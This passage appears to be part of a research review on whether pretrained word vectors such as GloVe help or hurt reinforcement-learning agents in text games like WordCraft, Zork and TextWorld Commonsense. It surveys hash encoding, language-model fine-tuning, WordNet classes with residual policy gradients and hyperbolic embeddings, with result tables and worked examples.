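Training an agent many times takes a lot of computation, so it would help to know in advance which vectors will generalise. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, studied this with a simulated robot finger that had to reach or push a cube. They pretrained 240 networks that each turned a camera image into ten numbers, froze the networks, and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs.

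The policies trained on cubes of four colours. Some tests used colours that the image network had seen in pretraining but the policy had not. Others used colours that were new to both, and some used the real robot. Träuble and colleagues then checked which properties of the ten numbers went with high rewards:

| Property of the representation | Colours new only to the policy | Colours new to both |
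|---|---|---|
| How well it reconstructs familiar images | Predicted reward | Did not |
| How well a small network can read the cube's position and other facts from it, on familiar images | Predicted reward | Poor guide |
| The same reading test on images with new colours | Predicted reward | Predicted reward, more strongly |
| Whether each number stands for a separate fact | No, after allowing for how readable the facts were | No |

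The best guide was thus a supervised test under the same kind of change that the agent would face. The test took about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube. It also helped to choose policies for the real robot, many of which could reach the cube without further training.

A WordCraft agent with GloVe resembles the policies tested on colours that were new to them but familiar to the image network. GloVe has vectors for the unseen goals, but the policy has never had to make those goals. This resemblance doesn't imply that better word vectors will lead to better agents, because the tasks differ. In the robot task, we know which facts matter, and the cube's position means the same thing whatever its colour. In WordCraft, we don't know which facts about a word determine its recipes, and those facts may differ from goal to goal. Träuble and colleagues also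 didn't vary the number of training colours or include random vectors, so their results can't show whether a good representation becomes a bad one when there are few training tasks.

Their method applies here better than their results do. A researcher could give a small network the vectors of a goal and a thing, train it on labelled examples from 70 goals to predict whether the thing is an ingredient, and test it on the remaining goals. Running this with GloVe, shuffled GloVe and random vectors would take little computation, so the researcher could repeat it with hundreds of different draws of 70 goals. If GloVe did worse than random vectors, accurate word knowledge would be doing harm even without rewards, exploration or a policy. If GloVe did better, the reversal would more likely come from how the agents learned from rewards, or from the advantage that classes gave to the other vectors.

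## What do other text games show about agents with and without word meaning?

Agents with random vectors can score as well as agents that read the text when tested on the game they trained on, but agents that use word meaning do better once the objects or the wording change. Most of the evidence comes from games that, unlike WordCraft, use whole sentences. In the adventure game *Zork I*, for example, the agent reads a description of a living room with a large rug and has to find the commands "move rug" and "open trap".

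### Playing without reading

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested how much an agent's score depends on the meaning of the text. Their agent was a Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN), which predicts the future reward of each possible command:

Q(o, a) = g([f_o(o); f_a(a)])

Here o is the text describing the situation and a is a command. The encoders f_o and f_a are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and turn it into a single vector. Another network, g, makes a prediction from the two vectors. The game supplies a list of commands that would have an effect, and the agent picks those with higher predictions more often. It learns its predictions as DQN does.

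Hash encoding replaces both encoders. It converts the whole text into an integer and uses that integer to seed a random number generator, which produces a vector. The same text always gets the same vector, but changing one word produces an unrelated vector. The agent can recognise a situation it has been in before, but nothing in the vectors connects the command "open trap" with a trap door in the description.

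Yao and colleagues trained each version on 12 adventure games from the Jericho collection, with three runs of 100,000 steps per game. The table shows scores as a share of each game's maximum, averaged over the games.

| Version of the agent | Final score | Best score seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full text, learned encoders | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Name of the location only, learned encoders | 0.12 | 0.35 |
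| Hash encoding | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Full text, learned encoders with an extra task | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Hash encoding beat the learned encoders on five games, tied on six and lost only on *Zork I*. Most of its lead comes from *Pentari*, where hashing raised the score from 26.5 to 51.9 out of 70. On the other 11 games, both versions average 0.20. The learned encoders therefore gave the agent no advantage. This is surprising, because a person would probably find the hashed games unplayable.

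The agent didn't need word meaning because it played the same game thousands of times, and the game responded in nearly the same way each time. It only had to recognise a situation and remember which command had worked. The version given only the name of its location reached scores almost as high during training but couldn't repeat them reliably, probably because it couldn't tell different situations in the same room apart.

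Random vectors may even help with memorising. They never change during training, so g always receives the same input for the same text. They also keep similar texts apart, which helps when one extra object in a long description changes what the agent should do. Yao and colleagues suggested both explanations but didn't test them separately. To check whether the result depended on the games being predictable, they ran each game once with random events that varied between episodes. The learned encoders and hash encoding both averaged about 17% of the maximum.

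They also tested whether what the encoders learned in *Zork I* helped in *Zork III*, a similar game with a maximum of seven points. They froze the encoders and trained the rest of the agent on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. Hash encoding scored about 0.3, and the ordinary learned encoders scored lower. The hash agent has no learned encoder to carry over, so its score is what an agent gets by starting afresh. Reusing the ordinary encoders from *Zork I* therefore hurt performance on *Zork III*.

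The encoders with an extra task scored about 1, more than any version had scored after 100,000 steps on *Zork III* alone. They had to identify the agent's command from the texts before and after it, and write that command out in words. This forces them to keep information about the text even when it doesn't help to predict rewards in *Zork I*. The differences are less than one point in a single pair of games, so they are weak evidence about transfer in general. But in this case, a text encoder that had learned only from rewards did hinder the agent in a new game.

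### Where memory runs out

Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* that random codes fail at one problem but help when the current text leaves out something the agent needs to know. In *Zork I*, for example, the living room may look the same before and after the agent has dealt with a dark place below, although the right command differs. The agent may also need a lantern that it last saw in another room.

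Gu and colleagues gave the agent a record of its current location and the latest description of every location it had visited. They turned this record into random vectors, which I will call a state code, and added them to the output of the learned encoders. For comparison, they tried a code for the game's true internal state, which players can't see. They used six Jericho games, chosen because agents with more elaborate ways of tracking the past had done well on them.

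| Information the agent receives | Average share of the maximum score |
|---|---|
| Current text, learned encoders | 0.28 |
| Current text, hash encoding | 0.34 |
| Learned encoders and state code | 0.36 |
| State code without learned encoders | 0.21 |
| Learned encoders and true state code | 0.37 |
| True state code without learned encoders | 0.22 |

The state code did almost as well as the true one, so a simple record was enough to solve the memory problem. The code explains only part of the rise from 0.28 to 0.36, because the new agent also had the extra task from the earlier experiment and a better way of combining texts. Removing either of these lowered the agent's score on *Zork I*.

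Removing the text encoders hurt performance far more. The score on *Zork I* fell from 51.2 to 4.1, although on *Detective* it fell only from 289 to 281. A code that identifies each state perfectly still couldn't replace the encoders, because it treats two states as unrelated even when they differ only in whether a window is open.

Ordinary hash encoding scored 0.34, while the true state code alone scored only 0.22, even though both use random vectors. Ordinary hash encoding did better because it uses separate vectors for the latest message, the agent's possessions and the description of its location. Two situations in which the agent carries the same things therefore share part of their representation, so some of what the agent learns in one applies to the other.

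A house with ten doors, each open or closed, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. An agent with one random vector per state has to learn about each state separately. If it instead has one vector for each position of each door, 20 vectors are enough to describe every state, and what the agent learns about the front door can apply whatever the positions of the other doors.

WordCraft's random embeddings give "water" the same vector in every task, so the agent can use what it learned about water when it meets a new combination of familiar things. Hash encoding's success on a single game and its failure on new texts are therefore both poor guides to how random embeddings will perform in WordCraft.

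### New objects in a familiar kind of house

*Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge* (Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues, 2020) introduces TextWorld Commonsense, a set of games in which an agent tidies a house. The agent earns a point for putting an object where people would normally keep it, such as an apple in the refrigerator. The games use 190 kinds of object. The training games and one test draw on two thirds of these, and a second test draws on the remaining third.

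Easy games have one object in one room. Medium games have two or three objects in one room, and hard games have six or seven in one or two rooms. Choosing the right location can be subtle even in an easy game. In one laundry room, the agent finds dirty underpants and has to put them in the washing machine. The clothes drier might be a sensible place if they were clean.

GloVe sometimes places wrong locations too close to the right one. To check the games' answers, Murugesan and colleagues used GloVe to find wrong locations whose names were similar to the right one. People rejected these locations in 253 of 300 ratings. An agent that replaces the right location with the nearest one in GloVe will therefore usually make a mistake, like the WordCraft agent that uses milk instead of egg to make pasta.

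*On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gruppi, Dan and colleagues, 2025) compared hash encoding, GloVe and several language models in these games. The GloVe agent used a recurrent network to combine the word vectors. ALBERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and XLNet are language models similar to BERT, and all four stayed frozen. The table shows the share of available points that each agent earned.

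| Encoder | Easy, known objects | Easy, new objects | Medium, known objects | Medium, new objects | Hard, known objects | Hard, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| GloVe | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| ALBERT | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| MPNet | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
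| XLNet | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The contrast is clearest in the medium games, where hash encoding and GloVe both scored 0.58 with known objects. With new objects, hash encoding fell to 0.15, while GloVe fell only to 0.43 and ALBERT hardly fell. Collell and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs, where GloVe made little difference unless the words were new.

The language models' advantage over GloVe is less consistent. In the hard games with new objects, GloVe scored 0.26 and none of the language models scored above 0.19. All the agents did badly there and nearly always used up their 50 moves. With known objects, hash encoding did much better on medium games than on easy ones, while every other agent did worse on the medium games. Gruppi and colleagues don't explain this odd result.

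The gap between hash encoding and GloVe also overstates the value of knowing what words mean. Suppose the agent has learned to put a plate in the cupboard and must now put away a bowl. Under hash encoding, the whole command "put bowl in cupboard" gets an unfamiliar vector. With a random vector for each word, only "bowl" would be new, and the agent would still recognise "put", "in" and "cupboard". The experiment had no agent with random word embeddings and the same recurrent network as the GloVe agent, so we can't tell how much of GloVe's lead comes from word meaning and how much from recognising familiar words in a new sentence.

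Still, these results may come from a low-data setting. Höpner and colleagues note that agents in TextWorld Commonsense normally train on only five games, and they used 90 to test class abstraction. If Gruppi and colleagues kept to five, their agents handled only 10 to 15 objects in the medium training games. Even so, GloVe was clearly better than hash encoding with new objects.

This would count against the idea that GloVe always hurts the agent when there are few training tasks. The games reward the agent for following common sense, so much of what it learns about one object also applies to similar ones. For example, plates and bowls usually go in the same cupboard. In WordCraft, by contrast, similar things often have different recipes.

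The choice of pretrained vectors also matters. Murugesan and colleagues replaced GloVe with Numberbatch, which combines information from text with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. In medium games with new objects, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.80. The gain was only 0.02 in both the easy and the hard games, and the GloVe agent's medium score varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 0.18). Other pretrained embeddings may therefore do better than GloVe, but Numberbatch may not help this much everywhere.

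### Can rewards damage what a language model has learned?

Many agents for text games fine-tune their language model on the rewards. Gruppi and colleagues argue that this makes the model lose useful information about words, a problem they call semantic degeneration.

Their main example comes from *Zork I*. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's vector for "bloody axe" was closer to its vector for "kitchen". Both terms appear in a sequence early in the game where the agent gets a reward. The vectors for "egg" and "nest" had moved away from the vector for "chicken", a word the game never uses. These changes might suit *Zork I*, but axes have little to do with kitchens in general.

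This picture is a useful illustration, but it shows only a few words. Gruppi and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions to draw it, which can distort distances. They didn't measure how much such shifts affected the agent's choices.

The scores show more clearly that fine-tuning went badly. Gruppi and colleagues trained agents on the same 12 Jericho games as Yao and colleagues, using frozen and fine-tuned versions of ALBERT and RoBERTa. The frozen version had the higher average in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Here are four of the games:

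| Game | RoBERTa, frozen | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | 290.0 | 57.9 | 99.5 |
| Ludicorp | 12.1 | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Pentari | 27.3 | 22.0 | 25.0 |
| Zork I | 26.9 | 3.9 | 24.0 |

Overfitting doesn't fully explain the fine-tuned agents' poor results, because they did badly even on the games they trained on. A better explanation, also from Gruppi and colleagues, is that as the language model changes, the same text produces a different vector from one episode to the next, so the rest of the agent has to keep relearning what its input means. Hash encoding and frozen models avoid this problem.

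If unstable training is the cause, more limited fine-tuning might work. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that training a small set of added weights helped, while unrestricted fine-tuning was unstable. However, the task was to estimate how much influence an agent's actions have rather than to win a game.

Fine-tuning sometimes works better than freezing a pretrained model. *An Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents for Text-based Games* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a fully fine-tuned BERT did better than a frozen one but trained more slowly.

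Gruppi and colleagues also tested their agents on reworded versions of the training games. In one version, a language model paraphrased the text, and in another, a program replaced nouns with synonyms or more general terms from WordNet. On *Zork I*, the frozen RoBERTa agent kept roughly the same score, the fine-tuned agent's score fell, and the hash agent scored no points.

The hash agent's failure was inevitable, since any rewording gives it an unrelated vector. The comparison between the RoBERTa agents is more informative, because both could in principle recognise a paraphrase. But the fine-tuned agent had learned so little of the original game that its drop in score is hard to interpret. A better comparison would use frozen and fine-tuned agents with equal scores before the rewording.

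The results on the original games also depend heavily on the rest of the agent. Yao and colleagues' hash agent scored higher than the frozen RoBERTa agent here on eight of the 12 games and tied on three. On *Deephome*, it scored 58 against 7. The two studies used different training algorithms, and differences in the algorithm can easily outweigh differences in the encoder, so these scores don't show that hashes are better than RoBERTa.

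### GloVe on a hundred training games

Chen and colleagues come closer to testing whether GloVe itself encourages overfitting. They used TextWorld, the software behind TextWorld Commonsense, to generate games in which the agent collects coins, hunts for treasure or follows a cooking recipe. The agents trained on 100 games and then played 20 they had never seen.

Chen and colleagues combined each of four sources of word vectors with four networks for reading text: two recurrent networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. Three of the sources, GloVe, FastText and BERT, were pretrained. The fourth was an untrained layer, whose vectors contained no information about meaning at the start and then changed in response to rewards.

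On the training games, the untrained layer did best with every network, reaching average scores close to 1, and GloVe did best among the pretrained vectors. On unseen games, the untrained layer and GloVe did poorly, while FastText and BERT did better with three of the four networks. With the transformer, the source of the vectors made little difference. Chen and colleagues concluded that GloVe and the untrained layer made the agents "overfit the training set".

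Pretrained knowledge can't fully explain this, even though the result resembles GloVe's fall in WordCraft. FastText also learns its vectors from large amounts of text but didn't have the same problem, while the untrained layer did, though it started with no knowledge of word meaning. The experiment doesn't show GloVe falling behind vectors that lack word meaning, because the untrained layer did poorly too.

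The untrained layer also differs from frozen random embeddings because training can adjust its vectors to fit the 100 games very closely. This may explain both its high training scores and its poor results on new games. An agent with frozen random vectors might have done better or worse.

Chen and colleagues say that 100 TextWorld games have very little variety in their vocabulary, so an unseen game may mostly rearrange familiar words and rooms. Playing it well requires a good general exploration strategy, which word vectors do little to provide.

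I would not put much weight on this experiment, because Chen and colleagues give smoothed curves but no table of scores for the word vectors, and they don't separate the effect of the vectors' meaning from that of their size or arrangement. Their result is still a reason to compare several kinds of pretrained vectors in WordCraft, since the others may not have GloVe's problems.

### Right names, wrong names and no names

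Recent experiments with large language models change the names in a game but not its rules. This separates the effect of the names' meaning from the effect of merely having distinct names.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave models the complete rules of 35 games in a formal language. The models had to work out the exact state of the game after five moves. Some versions replaced the original names with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term1", or unrelated dictionary words, so a chess piece might be called a "chair". The table shows how often each model got the whole state right.

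| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 64% | 58% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 41% | 43% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39% | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

All four models did best with the original names and worst with dictionary words, so meaning helped when it matched the game, and a wrong meaning was worse than none. The dictionary words are like GloVe vectors shuffled among the words, and the random strings are like random embeddings. But these models were given the rules and received no rewards, so the experiment tests how well they apply rules, not how they generalise from a few goals.

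*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from a few examples. The agent reads accounts of earlier adventurers and must work out which weapon defeats a new guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and the guardian's role determines its colour, so a ranger who is also a berserker might require a colossal grey weapon. The agent sees six of the nine combinations of class and role, mixed with four misleading accounts, and must then work out the right weapons for the other three.

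Each task came in one version with ordinary words and one with nonsense names such as "vrel_A". The rules are deliberately unrelated to what the words mean, so a large guardian may require a small weapon. GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well in both versions. On the tasks about choosing an item, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.126 higher with nonsense names, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with efficiency. Zheng and colleagues call this a small advantage, but it is large relative to the model's average of about 0.3 on these tasks in the main experiment.

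Qwen could seldom state the rule in either version, and did no better when the names were nonsense. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the ordinary words may have led Qwen to make plausible but wrong choices, but the scores alone don't show this. On tasks about choosing and ordering steps, the names made no significant difference to either model.

### Which of these results bear on WordCraft?

None of these experiments combines new goals or objects, few training tasks, and agents that differ only in whether their word vectors carry meaning, so none directly tests GloVe's fall to last place in the 10% experiment.

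The Jericho results are the least relevant, despite the success of hash encoding, because they measure how well an agent remembers one game, while the WordCraft test measures how it handles goals it has never practised. An agent can do very well at the first and very badly at the second, as the hash agent did when Gruppi and colleagues changed the wording.

In *Zork I*, fine-tuning on rewards changed the vectors and made them a less accurate guide to meaning. The hypothesis about WordCraft is about a different failure, in which the policy learns to misuse the GloVe vectors even if they are perfectly accurate. Freezing the vectors would prevent the first failure but not the second.

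TextWorld Commonsense is more relevant because it tests new objects and probably uses few training games. Its results favour GloVe over hash encoding, but they don't compare GloVe with random word embeddings. They make it less likely that scarce training tasks alone make GloVe a handicap. How well word meanings match the rewards probably also matters. *HERO'S JOURNEY* supports this, since ordinary words gave no benefit there and may have done harm.

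The most useful next experiment outside WordCraft would therefore compare GloVe, shuffled GloVe and random word embeddings in the same network on TextWorld Commonsense. Researchers could vary the number of training games from five to 90 and, separately, change the correct locations so that similar objects no longer belong together. If GloVe did worse than the other two only when there were few training games and similar objects belonged in different places, the explanation proposed for WordCraft would have much stronger support.

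## Which kinds of prior knowledge and training are harder to overfit?

Classes such as "vertebrate" are probably harder to overfit than GloVe vectors, though classes can mislead an agent too. The main evidence is that Höpner and colleagues' agents with classes and random embeddings overtook the GloVe agent in WordCraft when all of them trained on a tenth of the goals. Researchers have tried other remedies, mostly on robots that learn by imitation, but apparently not on word embeddings in reinforcement learning.

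### Rewriting a state with classes

Höpner and colleagues take most of their classes from WordNet, which links each noun to more general nouns. For every object in the game, a program follows these links up to "entity". It merges the resulting chains wherever they meet, which produces a tree with the game's objects at the leaves and "entity" at the root.

The program then rewrites each state in several steps. Each step replaces only the words furthest from the root with the classes directly above them. Words closer to the root stay unchanged until the deeper words reach the same level, so goats, sheep and birds all become "vertebrate" at the same step.

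WordCraft's tree has 16 levels of classes above the individual objects. Some levels merge few objects, so Höpner and colleagues collapsed levels 9 to 15 in their main experiments to save computation.

The program makes some mistakes. WordNet lists several meanings for many words, and the program takes the first, so it could put "bat" among the animals when the game means sports equipment. It also found no match for 13 of WordCraft's 700 objects and placed them directly under "entity", which gives the agent no useful information.

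### Making the agent learn from classes first

At the ninth level of the tree, the agent can learn to make an airplane from a vertebrate (the bird) and a machine. But if there is also a goat on the table, the agent sees two vertebrates at that level and needs the lower levels to tell which one to pick.

Each level therefore has its own network, which scores the possible picks using that level's version of the state. If level 1 contains the individual objects and level n the broadest classes, the simplest policy adds up all the scores:

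π(a) = softmax( NN₁(s₁) + NN₂(s₂) + … + NNₙ(sₙ) )

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. Höpner and colleagues call this the sum method. Its weakness is that training doesn't push the agent to use the classes. The level-1 network can tell all the training objects apart, so it can earn full reward on its own, and what it learns may be useless for new objects.

Their alternative is the residual policy gradient. Let πᵢ be the policy that uses only level i and the levels above it:

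πᵢ(a) = softmax( NNᵢ(sᵢ) + … + NNₙ(sₙ) )

The agent always acts on π₁, which includes every level. But when training adjusts θᵢ, the weights of level i, it uses πᵢ instead:

change in θᵢ ∝ E[ Σₜ ∇_θᵢ log πᵢ(aₜ) · G ]

Here G is the episode's total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The broadest level trains independently of the others. Each lower level trains to correct the mistakes that remain after the levels above it have contributed to the score. All the levels train at the same time, but a lower level has little left to learn once the classes lead to the right choice.

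A small example shows the difference. Suppose an agent has one network for classes and one for objects, and must choose between a right thing and a wrong one. A network's lead is its score for the right thing minus its score for the wrong thing. Each rewarded pick raises a network's lead by a tenth of 1 − π, where π is the probability of the right pick. In the sum method, π comes from both networks, so they always get the same increase. In the residual method, the class network's increase depends only on its own probability. After about 290 rewarded picks, the leads are:

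| Method | Lead from classes | Lead from objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Suppose the agent meets new objects in familiar classes, and the object network's lead keeps its size but is as likely to favour the wrong thing as the right one. The sum agent then picks correctly 74% of the time on average, and the residual agent 92%. The residual agent's real advantage is probably smaller, because training algorithms often subtract the expected reward from G, which shrinks all the updates once the agent succeeds reliably.

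### A toy task with known classes

Höpner and colleagues first tested both methods on an artificial tree with 4,480 states at its tips. Every state and class had a random vector. They chose one level of the tree and assigned each class on that level one of five actions, which was the right action for every state in the class. The test used new states with new random vectors but kept the same classes.

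Both methods learned as quickly as an agent that saw only the relevant classes, and did as well on new states.

In a harder version, the correct action for half the states was drawn at random, regardless of class. Both methods still learned all the training states, including the exceptions, but did worse on new ones. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since no rule can predict a random action. But the sum method's performance dropped further, which suggests it relied more on memorised exceptions. The residual method also did better when the lowest classes contained only one state each.

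The harder version shows that an agent with classes can still overfit, because the network for individual objects can memorise whatever the classes don't explain. The experiments didn't vary the number of training states, so they don't show whether classes matter more when data is scarce.

### Classes in a household game

The next test used TextWorld Commonsense, the game about tidying a house. Each game had two rooms, two objects to put away and three objects already in the right place. Höpner and colleagues trained the agents on 90 games so that they would see many objects from each class.

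The baseline agent already had pretrained Numberbatch embeddings, and the other agents received extra knowledge. The table shows the share of available points each agent earned, averaged over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs for new objects.

| Extra knowledge | Known objects | New objects | Moves with new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 29.4 |
| Usual locations, from ConceptNet | 0.90 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 28.7 |
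| Hyperbolic embeddings | 0.83 | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 33.9 |
| WordNet classes, sum | 0.88 | 0.87 ± 0.17 | 26.2 |
| WordNet classes, residual | 0.93 | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 24.0 |
| Hand-made classes, sum | 0.97 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 19.6 |
| Hand-made classes, residual | 0.96 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 20.0 |

The residual agent with WordNet classes did as well with new objects as with known ones, while the baseline's performance dropped by 0.06 with new objects. The residual agent's lead of 0.09 over the baseline on new objects is more than five times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The sum agent with the same classes was less reliable because its performance collapsed late in training in some runs.

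The hand-made classes grouped objects by how they behaved in the game, including which actions earned rewards. Results with them show how well an agent can do when someone has already worked out which similarities matter, but this is rarely possible in practice.

Classes do better in these results than in those from WordCraft, probably because rules about classes are often right for household objects but rarely right for WordCraft's recipes.

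### Why did hyperbolic embeddings make the agent worse?

Hyperbolic embeddings are another way to give an agent the information in WordNet's tree. They place words in a curved space where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits a tree because it has more branches further from its root. General classes tend to lie near the centre and specific words near the edge.

When Höpner and colleagues joined hyperbolic vectors trained on WordNet to the baseline's Numberbatch vectors, the score on new objects fell from 0.85 to 0.75. GloVe's fall to last place in WordCraft is another case in which adding knowledge about words coincided with worse results.

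Overfitting to particular objects probably wasn't the main cause of the agent's drop on new objects, because its score fell nearly as much on known objects, from 0.91 to 0.83. Its training performance also got worse towards the end. The drop on known objects is better established, at more than three times its standard error, compared with about twice for new objects.

The network may have been unable to use the vectors properly. In a common type of hyperbolic space, the Poincaré ball, the distance between points u and v is

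d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)) )

Near the centre, two points 0.1 apart in ordinary distance are about 0.2 apart in hyperbolic distance, but if both are 0.99 from the centre, they are about 4.6 apart. If an ordinary network receives the coordinates, its inputs differ by 0.1 in both cases, so it can treat words that are far apart in WordNet as almost the same.

Work on other games suggests that curved space itself isn't the problem. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that agents tend to overfit to spurious features and proposed curved space to help them generalise. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that vectors far from the centre make training unstable. HYPER++, an agent designed to avoid this, strongly outperformed ordinary agents on five Atari games. However, its network used hyperbolic layers,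 and it learned its own representation of the screen instead of receiving fixed word vectors.

WordNet's tree therefore helped the agent when given as classes but hurt it when given as hyperbolic vectors, so the form of prior knowledge can matter as much as its content.

### Do classes offer fewer coincidences?

Classes should be harder to overfit because they leave out most of what is particular to a word, which gives the agent fewer misleading features to learn from. In the earlier coin-flip example with 70 training words, cutting the number of features from 300 to 30 would reduce the expected number of misleading ones from about seven to 0.7.

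Classes also let the agent combine experience from several words. If 70 training words fall into ten classes, the agent has about seven examples of each class but only one of each word. The thesis *Lost in abstraction* makes a similar point about agents that learn a model of their world. Abstraction loses information, but it can still improve performance because the agent pools samples it would otherwise treat separately.

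This argument can't fully explain the WordCraft result, because the class agents could memorise 70 goals at least as easily as the GloVe agent could. They had networks for many levels of classes, including one level with a separate random vector for each object.

A better explanation may be that random vectors kept memorised details from affecting new goals. A coincidence the agent learned about "egg" would have had little effect on "milk" through the object network, while the class networks could still transfer broader rules. Both the sum and the residual versions overtook GloVe, so the residual update wasn't essential.

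If this is right, adding classes to GloVe should protect an agent less than adding them to random embeddings when there are few goals. The residual method might reduce the problem by leaving the GloVe network less to learn.

An agent can also overfit to a class. If all the right ingredients in training happen to be foods, then "food" predicts reward perfectly, and the agent may then prefer every food in the game, including many it has never picked.

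### How broad should a class be?

Basu, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *EXPLORER* with an agent that writes explicit rules. After earning a reward in TextWorld Commonsense, the agent might form the rule that an apple goes in the fridge. It can add exceptions, such as rotten apples, and use WordNet to replace "apple" with a broader class. Using "fruit" extends the rule to oranges, but using "living thing" makes it far too broad.

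One version of the agent chooses the class with the highest information gain:

gain = p₁ · ( log₂ [p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)] − log₂ [p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)] )

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of rewarded and unrewarded examples that the rule covers before the agent adds the class, and p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards. (The first factor is p₁ because adding a class only narrows the rule.)

Suppose a rule starts with 10 rewarded and 10 unrewarded examples. Restricting it to "fruit" keeps four rewarded examples and no unrewarded ones, for a gain of 4. Restricting it to "food" keeps eight rewarded examples and four unrewarded ones, for a gain of 3.3, so the agent chooses "fruit". If the agent hadn't yet tried the four unrewarded foods, the gain would be 2.7 for "fruit" and 5.4 for "food", so it would choose the broader class. With little experience, a broad class can look safe because the agent hasn't encountered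 the exceptions.

The agent follows its rules when they apply and otherwise uses a neural network. These are its scores in games with new objects:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| With rules but no classes | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| With rules and all classes up to three levels up | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| With rules and classes chosen by information gain | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

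Adding classes improved the rules at every difficulty, which supports Höpner and colleagues' result even though the agent was very different. But classes account for only part of the improvement in hard games, since rules alone raised the score from 0.30 to 0.63.

In medium games, the agent with classes still did worse than the neural network alone. Basu and colleagues found that these games had new locations, such as a clothes line instead of a clothes drier, as well as new objects. Generalising about locations produced many false matches. One of the agent's learned rules put any "structure" in the fridge, though with low confidence.

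### When the classes are wrong

Höpner and colleagues also took classes for the household game from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and from ConceptNet. Both made learning harder.

DBpedia had entries for 146 of the 148 objects, but the program often matched a name to the wrong entry. As a result, objects with completely different meanings ended up in the same class.

ConceptNet lists several classes for one object. An airplane, for example, is an "aircraft", a "heavier-than-air craft" and a "fixed-wing aircraft". Höpner and colleagues averaged the vectors of all of an object's classes, which can hide what two objects have in common. If two objects have three classes each and share one, and the class vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the averages have a cosine similarity of only 1/3.

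The residual method suffered most from these errors. It trains the broad classes without help from the lower levels, so a bad class gives the lower levels more mistakes to correct. Training the classes this way stops the agent from relying on individual objects, but it also makes the agent depend more on the quality of its classes.

Even correct classes are less useful when they leave out details that matter. When 80% of WordCraft's goals were used for training, the classes helped less than GloVe did. A designer who expects plenty of varied training data may therefore do better with word vectors.

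### What else could reduce overfitting?

Other remedies change the training tasks, the features the agent sees or the connections it can learn. The evidence for each comes from a different kind of experiment:

| Remedy | Where researchers have tested it | Tested on word embeddings in reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Classes from a database | WordCraft and household games | Yes, including one comparison with GloVe on few goals |
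| More varied training goals | WordCraft and other text games | Partly, since GloVe did much better with 80% of goals than with 10% |
| A language model that selects relevant features | Robots that learn from demonstrations | Apparently not |
| Sparse links between words and attributes | Imitation in a small grid world | Apparently not |
| Fewer embedding dimensions or stronger weight penalties | Suggested by the mathematics | Apparently not for this problem |

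Training on more varied goals is the most direct way to keep an agent from overfitting to coincidences, but such goals can be hard to get. In *STARLING*, Basavatia, Murugesan and Ratnakar (2024) used the language model GPT-3 to help generate 100 short text games about everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta. They trained an agent on 75 of these games before training it on TextWorld Commonsense.

The extra games raised the agent's score from 0.81 to 0.85 in medium household games and from 0.57 to 0.64 in hard ones. These gains are small and averaged over three runs, and the agent also had more practice in total. Basavatia and colleagues left out the games with new objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether variety helped with new words.

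Generated games would be harder to use for WordCraft. A language model can invent plausible recipes, but they may differ from the test recipes. Training on them could teach the agent new mistakes.

### Letting a language model choose the features

In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a language model selects what a robot should pay attention to. The robot learns by imitation, copying demonstrations without receiving rewards.

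Given an instruction such as "Bring me something to drink water out of", GPT-4 judges which of 29 types of object the target could be and which of 81 colours or textures it could have. A program then produces an image in which the pixels of matching objects are 1 and all others are 0. The robot's policy sees only this image, so it can't learn an accidental link between success and, say, an object in the background.

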